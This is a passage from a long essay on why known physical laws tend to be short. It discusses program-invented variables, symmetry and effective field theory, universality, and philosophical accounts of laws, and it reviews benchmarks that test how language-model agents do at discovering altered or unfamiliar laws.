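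Zhang and Lipson designed their program to prefer variables that represent the system accurately, have simple dynamics and change smoothly from one frame to the next. They gave it no list of human quantities, yet its variables matched the human ones more closely than the earlier program's did. For systems with known variables, symbolic regression could express the program's variables as formulas using only sine, addition, subtraction and multiplication. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) also extracts smooth variables from videos of four systems and maps how they change from each possible state.

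These results suggest that human variables are less arbitrary than the 2022 experiment made them look. A searcher with no physics training might define many of the same ones if it preferred smooth, simple variables. That preference could also make it miss laws. For example, the friction on a block changes abruptly when the block goes from sticking to slipping, and a program that penalises jumps would tend to avoid the quantity that shows this most clearly.

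### Programs that define their own concepts

Programs have invented variables for decades. Kramer mentions BACON, whose developers began work in the 1970s and which could add new variables when it found certain relations in the data. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Its program starts with the objects in each experiment, the geometry, the experimental settings, and positions and times. It has to define everything else, including velocity, mass and energy, using algebra and rates of change.

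The researchers gave AI-Newton 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs, sloping planes and planets, and added random errors to the data. AI-Newton defines velocity as the rate of change of position. To define mass, it hangs each ball from the same spring and records how far the spring stretches. The stretch is proportional to the mass because the ball's weight mg balances the spring's pull. The program stores this procedure as part of the definition so it can find the mass of a ball used in a different experiment.

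AI-Newton can also define mass by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. The oscillation rate measures how strongly the ball resists acceleration (its inertial mass), whereas the spring's stretch measures how strongly gravity pulls on the ball (its gravitational mass). AI-Newton detects that the two masses always agree and keeps only one.

AI-Newton takes longer to arrive at energy. It first finds that total kinetic energy stays the same when balls collide elastically, and proposes this as a general law. The law fails when a spring is involved, so the program searches for a simple extra term that restores it and finds the energy stored in the spring. It later adds terms for gravity near the ground and for gravity between planets. In runs of up to 1,200 trials, it found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average, including conservation of energy and Newton's second law, apart from a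 factor of 2 in its conventions.

Concepts such as force make the laws much shorter. Under Newton's second law, for a ball on a slope attached to a spring, mass times acceleration plus a spring term and a gravity term equals zero along one axis. That equation takes 7 symbols if each force term counts as one. When Fang and colleagues write it in terms of positions and the direction of the slope, it takes 53. The definitions of the forces add length too, but the program has to find each one only once and can reuse it in other experiments.

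AI-Newton is good evidence that a program can build up mechanics from positions and times without being given quantities such as mass and energy. The order of discovery varied between runs, and the program still found the important laws when some experiments were randomly removed. But all the data came from Newtonian simulations, so the researchers knew that a compact set of concepts existed. They also chose the experiments, including a ball hanging from a spring, which isolates mass well. A harder test would be a simulated world with hidden quantities that the experiments did not isolate so well.

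In 2026, Posner and colleagues still listed finding variables at the right level of abstraction as an open challenge for equation discovery. A program that starts from positions avoids part of that challenge, because someone has already picked out the objects whose positions it uses. In a lava lamp, the blobs of wax merge and split, so there is no fixed list of objects to track.

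## The reply that nature is simple wherever one looks

Known laws may be short because laws in general are short. If no fish in the sea were less than two inches long, Eddington's ichthyologist would be right to say so, even though his net could never have caught a smaller one. Similarly, a very biased search for laws could still have produced a fair sample. A program that recovers known laws would then probably do about as well on unknown ones.

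Both explanations predict the short laws in textbooks, so those laws can't show which is right. The long tradition of believing that nature is simple can't show this either. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) traces how people kept this belief while repeatedly replacing the reasons for it. William of Ockham expected economy in nature because God created it, though he allowed that God could choose to use more causes than necessary. Few physicists would give that reason today. Anyone who makes this reply needs a reason to expect short laws that doesn't depend on which laws people happened to find, and physicists have proposed several.

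### Symmetry and locality

Worlds without elegant laws are easy to imagine, and Wilczek mentions that the designers of Super Mario Brothers have done so. Selection alone couldn't produce elegant laws in such a world, which is why he also credits symmetry and locality for the elegance of ours. Symmetry here means that the laws stay the same if an experimenter starts the clock later or moves the laboratory. Locality means that what happens at a place depends directly only on conditions right next to it.

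An example shows how much these two features rule out. Imagine dye spreading through water in a ring-shaped tube divided into 100 cells. Suppose the amount of dye in each cell changes at a rate equal to the sum of the amounts in all 100 cells, each multiplied by its own constant. The law then needs 100 × 100 constants, but each further assumption removes some of them.

| Assumption added | Constants left |
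|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| The law is the same all the way round the ring | 100 |
| Only the cell itself and its two neighbours matter | 3 |
| Left and right are equivalent | 2 |
| Dye never appears or disappears | 1 |

If cᵢ is the amount of dye in cell i, what remains is

rate of change of cᵢ = k(cᵢ₋₁ − 2cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁),

where k is the last constant. This is the law of diffusion, written for cells. It is short because of the assumptions, and nobody had to prefer short laws to get it.

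Wilczek adds that a coarser version of a local and symmetric law is also local and symmetric, so approximate laws keep much of the elegance of exact ones. For example, merging the 100 cells into 20 gives roughly the same equation, with k 25 times smaller.

The weak point is that the evidence for symmetry and locality comes from known laws, which are the sample in question. Wilczek expects the objection that this is circular. He answers that the laws of Archimedes, Kepler and Galileo once looked like unconnected miracles, and that physicists later derived them all from a deeper framework in which symmetry and locality dominate. This is better evidence than a list of short laws, because the framework also covers laws that people found independently of it. But he accepts that physicists trust symmetry and locality only because they have worked so far.

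Symmetry may be a less reliable guide to new laws from here on. In 2006, Wilczek expected it to lead physicists to Higgs particles, axions, decaying protons and the extra particles that supersymmetry requires. Physicists found a Higgs particle in 2012 but have not found any of the others.

A law can also be simple without being symmetric or local. In *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2025), the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen imagines a world whose matter fills the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate pattern produced by a very short rule. For each number c, the rule starts from zero and repeatedly squares the result and adds c. If the results stay within limits, there is matter at the point c. With c = −1, the results alternate between 0 and −1 forever, so that point has matter. With c = 1, they run 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and keep growing, so that point is empty. The rule has no useful symmetry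 in space or time, and physicists in that world who considered only local, symmetric equations would never find it.

### Why details fade at low energies

Effective field theory gives a more detailed account of why laws look simple at whatever scale physicists can reach. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) presents it as a way of organising physics by energy. High energies correspond to short distances, so an experiment at energy E cannot directly reveal details that belong to some much higher energy Λ. The argument has four steps:

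1. Write the Lagrangian as a sum of every term that the symmetries allow. The list is infinite. For the simplest kind of field, φ, it includes φ², φ⁴, φ⁶ and so on, as well as terms with rates of change. (Odd powers drop out if the laws stay the same when φ changes sign.)
2. Give each term a dimension d, which counts the powers of energy in its units. Each φ counts as one, and so does each rate of change.
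3. In four spacetime dimensions, each term and the constant in front of it must have four powers of energy between them. The constant therefore supplies 4 − d powers. If it comes from deeper physics at energy Λ, its size is roughly Λ^(4−d).
4. In an experiment at energy E, the effect of the term is then roughly (E/Λ)^(d−4).

The table shows what this means when E is a thousandth of Λ.

| Dimension of term | Example | Approximate effect |
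|---|---|---|
| 2 | φ² | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | φ⁴ | 1 |
| 6 | φ⁶ | One millionth |
| 8 | φ⁸ | One trillionth |

For this field, only three terms have a dimension of four or less: φ², φ⁴ and the square of the field's rate of change. The infinite list therefore reduces to these three, almost regardless of what happens at energy Λ. According to *Effective Field Theories*, a theory containing only terms of this kind is a natural outcome when there is a large gap between scales.

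Physicists call the terms above dimension four "irrelevant", but some of them have important effects. Enrico Fermi's 1930s theory of the weak force has a term of dimension six, for which Λ is the energy equivalent to the mass of the W boson, about 80 billion electronvolts. At 80 million electronvolts, E/Λ is a thousandth, so the term is reduced by a factor of a million. Yet *Effective Field Theory* points out that this term is the leading cause of neutrino scattering at low energies. Fermi could study such a small effect because no larger effect hid it. If a term of dimension six only adjusts an effect that larger terms already produce, experimenters need to measure that effect to about one part in a million to detect the adjustment. Raising the energy tenfold makes the adjustment a hundred times larger, which is one reason to build bigger accelerators.

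*Effective Field Theory and Heavy Quark Physics* calls "irrelevant" one of the worst misnomers in physics, because physicists learn about the deeper level from the terms given that name. The effects of these terms fade at low energies, which keeps accessible laws short but also makes the next level down hard to investigate.

The Higgs particle is a problem for this argument. Its mass comes from a φ² term whose coefficient should be about Λ², where Λ is the energy scale of the deeper physics. If Λ were 1,000 times the Higgs mass, the coefficient should be about a million times larger than it is. *Lectures on Effective Field Theory* (2015) calls the lightness of the Higgs a mystery. Some unknown mechanism may keep the Higgs light, or reasoning from scales may be less reliable than its successes suggest.

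It also doesn't show physicists which quantities to use. The force between quarks becomes very strong at low energies, where experimenters find protons, neutrons and mesons instead of separate quarks. These behave nothing like quarks, so someone with the correct equations for quarks would still have to find new variables before writing a short effective law. *Effective Field Theory and the Fermi Surface* likewise notes that the right fields at low energy may differ from those at high energy.

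The terms that survive can still add up to a complicated theory. The Standard Model, the most fundamental confirmed theory of matter, contains only terms of dimension four or less, but according to *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics* (2024), physicists find it ugly because it has 24 free parameters.

### The same law from different parts

Everyday matter behaves similarly. Systems made of different parts often follow the same law on a large scale, a pattern physicists call universality.

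Two particles move at random along a line of sites. At each step, particle A hops one site, while particle B stays where it is 75% of the time and otherwise hops two sites. Both are equally likely to hop left or right. After one step, A is never at its starting point, while B is there 75% of the time. After 100 steps, each has about an 8% chance of being at its starting point, and the chances for nearby sites match about as closely. By then the chances depend almost entirely on the mean and variance of the movement in a single step, which are the same for both particles.

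In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues calculated how microscopic details become harder to measure over time. In their model, a particle could stay put or hop up to three sites in either direction, with an adjustable probability for each of the seven options. They calculated how much data an observer would need to work out each combination of these probabilities. After one step, all seven were equally easy to measure. After several steps, the three easiest combinations were the rate at which particles appear or disappear, their average drift and how fast they spread out. These are the three terms of the general diffusion equation, and they match the three constants left in the dye example after locality. The other four combinations got harder to measure with every step. Machta and colleagues note that a water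 molecule's bond angle can't be inferred from a diffusion measurement and isn't needed to understand diffusion.

They also studied a model magnet, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, with 13 adjustable constants. They set it at its critical temperature, above which a magnet loses its magnetism, and observed fewer and fewer of the grid points. Only two combinations of constants stayed important, one measuring the distance from the critical temperature and the other the strength of the outside magnetic field. The same large-scale statistics describe a fluid near its critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Just below the fluid's critical temperature, T_c, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks roughly as (T_c − T)^0.33 for both water and carbon dioxide. The van der Waals equation gives a less accurate power of 0.5, so a more accurate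 law doesn't have to be longer than the one it replaces.

In both models, the details lost importance only in the coarse view. When Machta and colleagues observed every hop or every tiny magnet, they found no such steep ranking of constants. People are enormous and slow compared with molecules, so they usually get the coarse view without trying. This is also a selection effect, but it should keep producing simple laws for as long as people ask about large-scale behaviour.

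It also explains how people could find laws without understanding their microscopic causes. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) notes that physicists often deduced the form of an effective theory long before anyone had a microscopic theory. Adolf Fick, for example, published the law of diffusion in 1855, about half a century before most physicists accepted that atoms exist.

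### Simple laws from complicated rules

If many different sets of parts lead to the same simple law, that law is poor evidence about the parts. Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* illustrates this with cellular automata, computer models in which each cell of a grid changes step by step by a rule that depends on its neighbours. A wide range of them follow the same simple diffusion law at large scales, whether or not their rules are simple. Wolfram suspects that the vast majority of known physical laws arise in this way. If so, their simplicity may have little to do with the ultimate rule of the universe.

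Wolfram still believes that the ultimate rule is simple. He argues that it can't be too complex, because a limited number of laws could not describe what happens if the rule had about as many parts as there have been situations in the history of the universe. This argument excludes only extreme complexity, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that simple laws emerge from almost any rule. He also considers that there may be no ultimate rule, just an endless series of levels, each fairly simple.

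Some physicists have tried to derive the known laws from complicated ones. *Proceedings to the workshops 'What comes beyond the Standard model'* describes a project called random dynamics, which assumes that the fundamental laws are exceedingly complicated and practically picks them at random. According to *Multiple Point Criticality, Nonlocality, and Finetuning in fundamental physics*, the physicists hope that going to low energies "filters away" everything except the features of known physics. They derived the symmetry of special relativity, but only for a single species of particle on its own, which they concede is not an overwhelming success.

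That difficulty favours Wilczek's view that effective laws inherit their elegance from deeper laws that are also elegant. But *Effective Field Theory and the Fermi Surface* mentions a case where the long-distance theory is local even though the short-distance theory is not. So at least one of his two features can appear at a large scale without being present at a small one.

Universality therefore supports the reply for new effective laws, which may well be simple too, but not for the deepest laws. Suppose that a simple ultimate rule would produce simple large-scale laws 95% of the time, and a complicated one 90% of the time. If someone initially thought the two kinds of rule equally likely, learning that the large-scale laws are simple should raise their estimate for a simple ultimate rule only from 50% to 51%. The numbers are invented, but if Wolfram is right about emergence, the real probabilities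 of getting simple large-scale laws from the two kinds of rule would also be close together.

### Whether complicated laws count as laws

Simplicity could also be part of how people decide what counts as a law. Chen argues that simplicity is a guide to whether a statement is a law, but not to whether it is true. A looser theory that allows every spacetime Einstein's field equations allow, plus a few random ones, is much more complicated to state. Yet it can't be less likely to be true, because it is true whenever Einstein's theory is. So simpler statements are not, in general, more likely to be true. Someone could consistently give Einstein's theory a 65% chance of being true and the looser theory 66%, while giving the looser theory almost no chance of being the fundamental law.

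Chen thinks science depends on a preference for simple laws. The evidence that supports F = ma equally supports a law under which F = ma holds until some date far in the future and F = m⁵a/7 holds after that. Nobody takes the second law seriously, and Chen says this is because it is needlessly complicated. He offers no deeper justification for the preference, and he accepts that it would mislead physicists if the real laws were complicated.

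Physicists' preference for simple laws is a poor argument that nature is simple. Where the data fit both a simple law and a complicated one, they would put the simple one in the textbooks even if the complicated one were true. Precise enough data can rule out the simpler law, as they did for Mercury's orbit.

David Lewis's account seems to threaten the selection effect more directly, because it says that laws belong to the true system that best balances simplicity and strength. But Chen points out that the account guarantees only that the best system is no more complicated than a complete description of the world. In a sufficiently messy world, even the best system would be complicated, and so would its laws. The blog post *Chen on our access to the physical laws* agrees with this point but disputes his wider claim that Lewis's followers have no advantage in explaining how people can know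 the laws.

As Chen notes, Lewis's followers could respond that nothing in such a messy world deserves to be called a law. That would rule out some complicated laws by definition, but only when the whole system is unwieldy. Lewis wanted the system to be simple overall, and he also counted generalisations that follow from its axioms as laws. A long formula for the friction coefficient μ could therefore be a law if it followed from short laws about atoms. Otherwise, it could still count as a law if it added enough information to the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statement about gold spheres fails this test because it would make the system less simple while adding little of interest. A formula that gave μ for any two surfaces would add a great deal of information.

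The definition is also in dispute. In *Toward a Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, Chris Dorst argues that Lewis was wrong to define laws by a balance of simplicity and strength. Chen's account in *Laws of Physics* places no restriction on the form that fundamental laws can take.

Even if the objection were correct, it would affect only what we call these regularities. An engineer who needs a formula for μ needs it whether or not philosophers would call it a law, and a program that could find only short formulas would still miss it.

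### Where scales separate and where they don't

The reply works best for new effective laws in systems whose parts are much smaller than the scale of the behaviour people care about. Someone studying diffusion in a newly invented liquid can expect the law to have the usual few terms with different constants. A program's success on known laws of this kind should be a reasonable guide to its success on similar new ones.

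Corrections to known laws are short, as the reply claims, but they are still hard to find. Effective field theory restricts what the next terms can look like. For the Standard Model, it allows one kind of term of dimension five and 59 kinds of dimension six, not counting those that would let protons decay. Each is fairly short, so a physicist can search through all of them, and the hard part is again precise measurement.

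The reply gives little reason to expect the deepest laws to be simple. Because of universality, the known laws are weak evidence about the deepest ones, and symmetry and locality may not hold at the deepest level. *Effective Field Theory and Heavy Quark Physics* describes a "theorem of modesty", according to which no quantum field theory is complete at arbitrarily high energy.

For laws in quantities that nobody has defined, universality gives a reason to expect that a few combinations of quantities will largely determine a system's behaviour, but somebody still has to find those combinations. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn and Abbott, 2021) reviews methods that start from a complicated model and look for simpler ones with fewer parameters that explain the behaviour equally well. These methods are less useful where nobody has a complicated model to start from.

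Living matter is a harder case. Machta and colleagues found that a model of signalling inside cells also depended mostly on a few combinations of its parameters. Measuring the least important combinations they plotted would take about ten billion times more data than measuring the most important one. This is encouraging, but it describes a model that biologists wrote, which may leave out things that matter in a real cell. The important combinations may also be too complicated to write as a short formula. Machta and colleagues add that researchers can't simplify models in the same systematic way where scales don't separate.

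Glasses have no clear gap between fast and slow molecular rearrangements. A glass is a liquid that stopped flowing before its molecules could arrange themselves into a crystal, and those molecules can rearrange over anything from a tiny fraction of a second to many years. Its density depends on how fast it cooled, so two pieces of the same glass can behave differently at the same temperature and pressure. A law that used only present conditions would therefore need extra quantities to represent the glass's history.

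Turbulence has no gap in size between large eddies and small ones. At a Reynolds number of a million, the largest eddies are roughly 30,000 times as wide as the smallest, with eddies of every size in between, so a physicist who wants to ignore the small ones has no obvious cutoff. Physicists can sometimes manage without a gap. Fluctuations near a critical point also come in all sizes, and physicists handle those with the renormalisation group, a method for calculating how a law's constants change as finer details are averaged out. They have had much less success with it in turbulence.

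Short laws can be found even in turbulence. In 1941 Andrey Kolmogorov predicted that the average squared difference in velocity between two points a distance ℓ apart grows as ℓ^(2/3), over a wide range of distances. Measurements deviate only slightly from this. Kolmogorov derived the prediction by assuming that eddies in this range depend on the larger ones only through the rate at which energy flows down from them. That assumption was an inspired guess, and we can't tell from the general arguments for simplicity when a guess like it will work.

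## What happens when AI systems are tested on unfamiliar laws

Researchers can test an AI system on laws it has never seen to learn how well it might do on undiscovered ones, which general arguments can't show. Since 2025, several teams have done this with large language models. In most of these tests, the model works as an agent that chooses experiments in a simulated world, reads the results and submits a law. Scores usually fall as the laws become less familiar, by an amount that depends on the model and on what is unfamiliar about the law.

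### How the mix of laws changes a success rate

A program's overall success rate is an average over the laws in the test. If the laws come in K classes of difficulty, then

overall success = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where w_k is the share of laws that are in class k, and s_k is the program's success rate in that class. The table applies this to an invented program.

| | Easy laws | Medium laws | Hard laws | Overall success |
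|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the class | 90% | 50% | 10% | – |
| Shares in a test built from known laws | 70% | 25% | 5% | 76% |
| Shares among the unknown laws | 10% | 30% | 60% | 30% |

Only the mix of laws has changed, as with the 100 invented laws in the opening section. The shares are made up, but in the discovery model described earlier, they shift in this direction whenever people find easy laws faster than hard ones.

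Nobody knows what share of the undiscovered laws belongs to each class, so researchers can't correct a test score by reweighting it, as pollsters do when their sample has too many retired people. But if researchers report the success rate for each class, readers can try different shares and see how much the overall score changes.

Reweighting fails if one of the classes contains no known laws. If people had never found a law in the hard class, no test on known laws could measure the program's success rate there, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. With the shares in the last row, its overall success rate on unknown laws could then be anywhere from 24% to 84%.

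It also fails if success depends on a trait that the classes leave out. For example, some laws involve a latent variable, an unmeasured quantity that affects the data. Suppose that 20% of the known medium laws have one, and that the program solves 10% of those and 60% of the others. Its average success rate on known medium laws is then 50%, as in the table. If 80% of the unknown medium laws have a latent variable, the program will solve only 20% of the unknown medium laws, and its overall success rate will be 21% instead of 30%. To forecast how well the program will do on unknown laws, we therefore need to know which traits make a law hard for it.

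### Longer laws and messier experiments

In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) varied two such traits separately. They started with 12 textbook laws, including Newton's law of gravitation, and altered them by changing an operation or a number, such as an exponent. These changes made the units inconsistent, so the researchers also adjusted the units of each law's constant. An easy law has one or two alterations, a medium law has one or two more than an easy law, and a hard law has one or two more than a medium law.

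Each of the 108 altered laws appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent measures the law directly. For gravity, it picks two masses and a distance and reads off the force. In the other two settings, the law is one step in a longer calculation. The agent is given the other equations but sees only the final result, so it might have to work out the force from how a body moves. An answer counts as correct if the formula has the right form, whatever the values of its constants.

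Yu, Feng and colleagues have since run newer models on NewtonBench, though only lightweight ones (*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, 2026). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the newer models in the last two rows.

| Model | Easy law, measured directly | Hard law, measured directly | Easy law, complex system | Hard law, complex system | All tasks |
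|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90 | 88 | 73 | 40 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 69 | 63 | 17 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94 | 57 | 76 | 13 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 25 | 42 | 7 | 38 |

GPT-5 does almost as well on hard laws as on easy ones when it can measure them directly. Its score drops sharply only when a hard law is also part of a complex system. The other models in the table score lower on harder laws even without a complex system. Zheng and colleagues point out that their harder laws are both more complex and further from the originals, so the test can't separate the effect of complexity from that of unfamiliarity.

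These results also show how much a real system's score can depend on the mix of laws. NewtonBench has equal numbers of tasks in its three settings. If 70% of the tasks involved direct measurement, 25% a simple system and 5% a complex one, GPT-5 would score 85%. With shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, it would score 68%. The same change would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 79% to 55%. GPT-5 would lose less because its scores differ less across the settings.

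Even these classes leave out important traits. Averaged over the models, success on the heat transfer laws fell from 68% in the simplest setting to 3% in the complex one, while success on the laws for the speed of sound fell only from 60% to 45%. A forecast based on the setting alone would be badly wrong about both. Random measurement error also lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy, by 12–16% even at the lowest noise level tested, 0.0001.

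Some failures have little to do with the law itself. Yu and colleagues examined 243 runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on NewtonBench. In 25% of them, the model made claims that its data did not support, such as by misreading a result. In 17% it explored too narrow a range of ideas, and in 16% it kept a hypothesis after recognising that the evidence conflicted with it.

The team then built EpiCompass, a program that makes a model record its hypotheses and the evidence for and against each, then review that record before submitting an answer. This raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's overall score from 38% to 53%, and its score on hard laws in complex systems from 7% to 18%. This process can evidently recover part of the drop, but most of the hardest tasks remain unsolved.

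### Recalling a law or discovering one

A language model that correctly answers that gravity follows Gm₁m₂/r² may have worked this out from the measurements or remembered it from the physics it was trained on. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* introduces SciLaws-Bench, a September 2026 test built to distinguish the two. The researchers tested 14 models on its 118 problems, which come from current research in six disciplines.

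The first test checked what the models remembered. Each model received only a description of the inputs and the output, with no data, and was asked for the formula five times. A model counted as recalling the formula if at least three of its answers had the right structure. All 14 models recalled the published formula for 11 problems, only some did for 61, and none did for 46.

Each problem has two versions. In one, the model gets real data and tries to find a formula that predicts new data better than the best published one. In the other, the researchers add new structure to a published formula, such as an extra term for how earthquake shaking weakens with distance, and build a simulator that follows the altered law. The model has to recover that law by running experiments. The table compares the two extremes of recall, averaged over the models.

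| | Formulas every model recalls | Formulas no model recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers at least the published part of the altered law | 92% | 61% |
| Recovers the full altered law | 12–13% | 12–13% |
| Beats the published formula on real data | 12% | 36% |

Memory helps models a lot in recovering the published part of a law, but apparently doesn't help them recover the whole law. Of the runs that recovered the published part, about one in seven also recovered the rest on familiar problems, compared with about one in five on unfamiliar ones. Perhaps a model is more likely to stop once it recognises a formula, although the added terms may also have differed in difficulty. The Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, is an extreme case. All 14 models recovered the published form, but none found what the researchers had added.

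Models varied widely around the average of 12–13%. GPT-4o-mini never recovered a full altered law, while GPT-6 did so on 42% of all problems and on 39% of those whose published formula no model recalled. GPT-6 did nearly as well without the help of memory, so it was probably inferring much of each law from its experiments.

The last row of the table shows that models beat the published formula three times as often on the problems that none of them could recall, which seems to contradict the selection effect. GPT-6 beat it on 59% of those problems and 36% of the familiar ones. One likely reason is that famous formulas are harder to beat. GPT-5.5 recalled the standard formula for how gravity varies with latitude and only matched it, but it easily beat the published formula for the efficiency of industrial chillers. Geodesists have had far longer to perfect their formula, and few people outside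 the cooling industry have tried to improve the one for chillers.

A better fit also doesn't mean that a model has found the law. On one problem in nuclear physics, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. When the researchers compared pairs of answers to the same problem, the answer that fitted new data better also better met the scientific requirements from the literature only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. GPT-5.5 beat the published formula on data for atmospheric carbon dioxide, but when the researchers gave it an altered law for the same quantity, it recovered only the general trend.

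In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) made an altered version of each of 20 classical laws. They gave nine models four measurements and asked for the exact formula. The original and altered laws had exactly the same interface, which makes the comparison cleaner. The models' success rates ranged from 18% to 67% on the original laws, but every model scored zero on the altered versions.

Memory must explain a good part of this gap. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine on the original laws, predicted their results fairly well without any measurements, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the zeros don't prove that the models can't discover laws. Four measurements can confirm a formula that someone already suspects, but they are usually too few to identify an unfamiliar one, because many formulas fit them. A human physicist with no other clues would probably have failed too.

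In the same study, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the original and altered formulas for laws from recent papers and asked which one applied. It needed only one experiment to get more than 95% of them right. So the model has little trouble choosing between candidates but struggles to come up with the right one. In nearly half of its failures, the main fault was not recovering the exact equation. The researchers observe that strong models tend to fit the data with polynomials instead of reasoning from physical intuition. Such a formula can predict well over the range of the data and still be useless as a law, because it may fail outside that range.

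### Variables that nobody lists

DiscoverPhysics (May 2026) mostly leaves the model to work out which quantities matter, whereas SciLaws-Bench, NewtonBench and SciGame specify them. DiscoverPhysics has 22 simulated worlds of moving particles, where forces may change over time, act through an extra dimension, or come partly from invisible particles. The model chooses where to put test particles and when to measure them, and gets their positions back with about 5% random error. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. To pass, it needs a prediction error below 10% and a grade of at least 0.9 for the explanation, which another language model marks against a human-written rubric.

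The best of the 11 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them with five attempts at each. GPT-5.5 passed 36% in five attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, had passed less than 5%, so models are improving quickly. The strongest models consistently failed in worlds with a hidden structure, such as "dark matter", extra dimensions or three species of particle that interact differently.

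GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave slightly better explanations. Claude's explanations kept improving with more rounds of experiments, while GPT-5.5's stopped improving after about four rounds, even as its predictions became more accurate. The researchers interpret this as GPT-5.5 tending to settle on one kind of law early and then adjust its constants. That would be a serious weakness when the latent variable is an unseen particle, because adjusting the constants can't make up for leaving the particle out of the law.

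The scores also contain some faults of the test. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, checked whether the allowed experiments could settle what the rubrics ask for in the 11 public worlds. In two of them, the force follows

F ∝ 1/r^(3 − 2α),

where α comes from an exotic mathematical operator called a fractional Laplacian. The rubric gives top marks for naming the operator and lower marks for describing an ordinary power law. But for every value of α there is a power law with exactly the same force, so no experiment could tell the two descriptions apart. In these two worlds, all 15 of the model averages with accurate predictions fell short on the explanation. In worlds without such problems, 5 of 9 did.

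This doesn't excuse the failures on dark matter, because Shetty and Braga-Neto found that ordinary experiments in that world could separate the number of hidden particles from the strength of their pull. Even so, no model's explanations averaged above 0.56, and the prediction errors were the largest on the leaderboard. In the extra-dimension world, only 5 of the 65 experimental designs they examined could determine the size of the dimension, so an agent had to know fairly well what to look for. The three-species world may no longer be too hard for models, since one averaged 0.94 on its explanations there.

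Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ULTRADISCOVERY*, tried to measure how much of the difficulty comes from having the wrong variables. Their world, which is not much like physics, has five work areas full of objects with instruments attached. Several objects can belong to one hidden individual, which takes turns acting through them. But an opening lesson teaches that each object is a separate individual working at its own rate, and every case in the lesson fits that description. At the end of each cycle, maintenance merges the hidden individuals until only nine remain for 36 objects, so most of the objects fall silent.

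Each of 11 models had 200 actions to explain these stalls and predict the result of a new intervention. On average, the models rejected the lesson's theory in 46% of their runs, but none proposed the hidden individuals or redefined the variables. They were roughly in the position of an astronomer who knew that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's law but had no theory to replace it.

In another version, the researchers gave the models a document that described, in general terms, the hidden individuals and how they work. The models ordered three times as many interventions but established only about one more of the 18 findings available in that world, which suggests that missing variables were not the main obstacle. They still had to combine evidence from the five areas, and this was hard even with the right concepts.

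Li and colleagues also tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each running in its own company's agent software. One of them redefined the variables without being given the document. Neither made an exact prediction within 200 actions, although a script written with knowledge of where to look can collect the necessary readings in 39. When given 600 actions, the document, and records that lined up the evidence from different areas, one system made an exact prediction once.

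### Noticing that there is something to find

In all of these tests, the agent knows there is a law to discover, but scientists often don't. Wilhelm Röntgen was not looking for a new kind of radiation when he saw his screen glow. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (October 2026) describes LongChang, a test that gives the model no task. It places the model in a simulated room with balls and boxes, which the model can push, throw and lift. The model can also build tools, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. Fourteen of the 15 rooms have one altered law, and the model gets no hint of this.

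A run counts as a discovery only if the model states the altered law correctly and its experiments support everything it claims. GPT-6 Astra did this in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. The evidence requirement explains some of these failures. Claude Opus 5 identified the law correctly in 16.7% of its runs, close to GPT-6 Astra's 19%, but none of its reports met the evidence requirement.

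In one room, a constant force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object briefly pauses that force. GPT-6 Astra had planned to test a collision, but while it was holding a blue ball, the red ball started moving again. It postponed the collision test, measured how long the pause lasted, and checked whether pushing the blue ball would also reset the pause. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued its original tests.

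To test the effect of a task, the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered, asked it to find them, and gave it a clue about the particular room. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6%, and it needed fewer turns. Because the researchers added the task and the clue together, the test doesn't show which helped more. But more than 70% of the runs still failed, so the lack of a task is not the main reason for the low scores.

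Raising GPT-6 Astra's limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because it still stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions unanswered. The ability to build tools mattered more. Without it, the model's discovery rate was only 4.8%.

A model that suspected altered laws everywhere would find more of them, but it would also report many that don't exist. The room with ordinary physics tests for this. Across the 12 models, the judge rejected 36% of the reports on that room because they claimed an altered law or explained normal behaviour without enough evidence. One model concluded that a grey floor tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball had already been moving before the push.

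### How well altered laws stand in for unknown ones

Altered laws are useful tests because the researchers know the right answer and the model can't have memorised it, but they are not a sample of the unknown laws of nature. People designed them, or set up the programs that did, and most are short variations on known equations. In SciLaws-Bench, language models proposed the variants and a final judge picked the winner partly for its simplicity, a preference that may also have affected which laws are in textbooks. *DiscoverPhysics* has stranger laws, but its researchers acknowledge that they designed every world themselves and that the systems are small.

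The tests are probably too easy, because most of the altered worlds have few variables and clean measurements, and nearly all of them are certain to have a compact law. An unknown law might have 15 variables, several of them undefined, and the data might come from faulty instruments. A researcher studying friction also can't be sure that a compact law exists.

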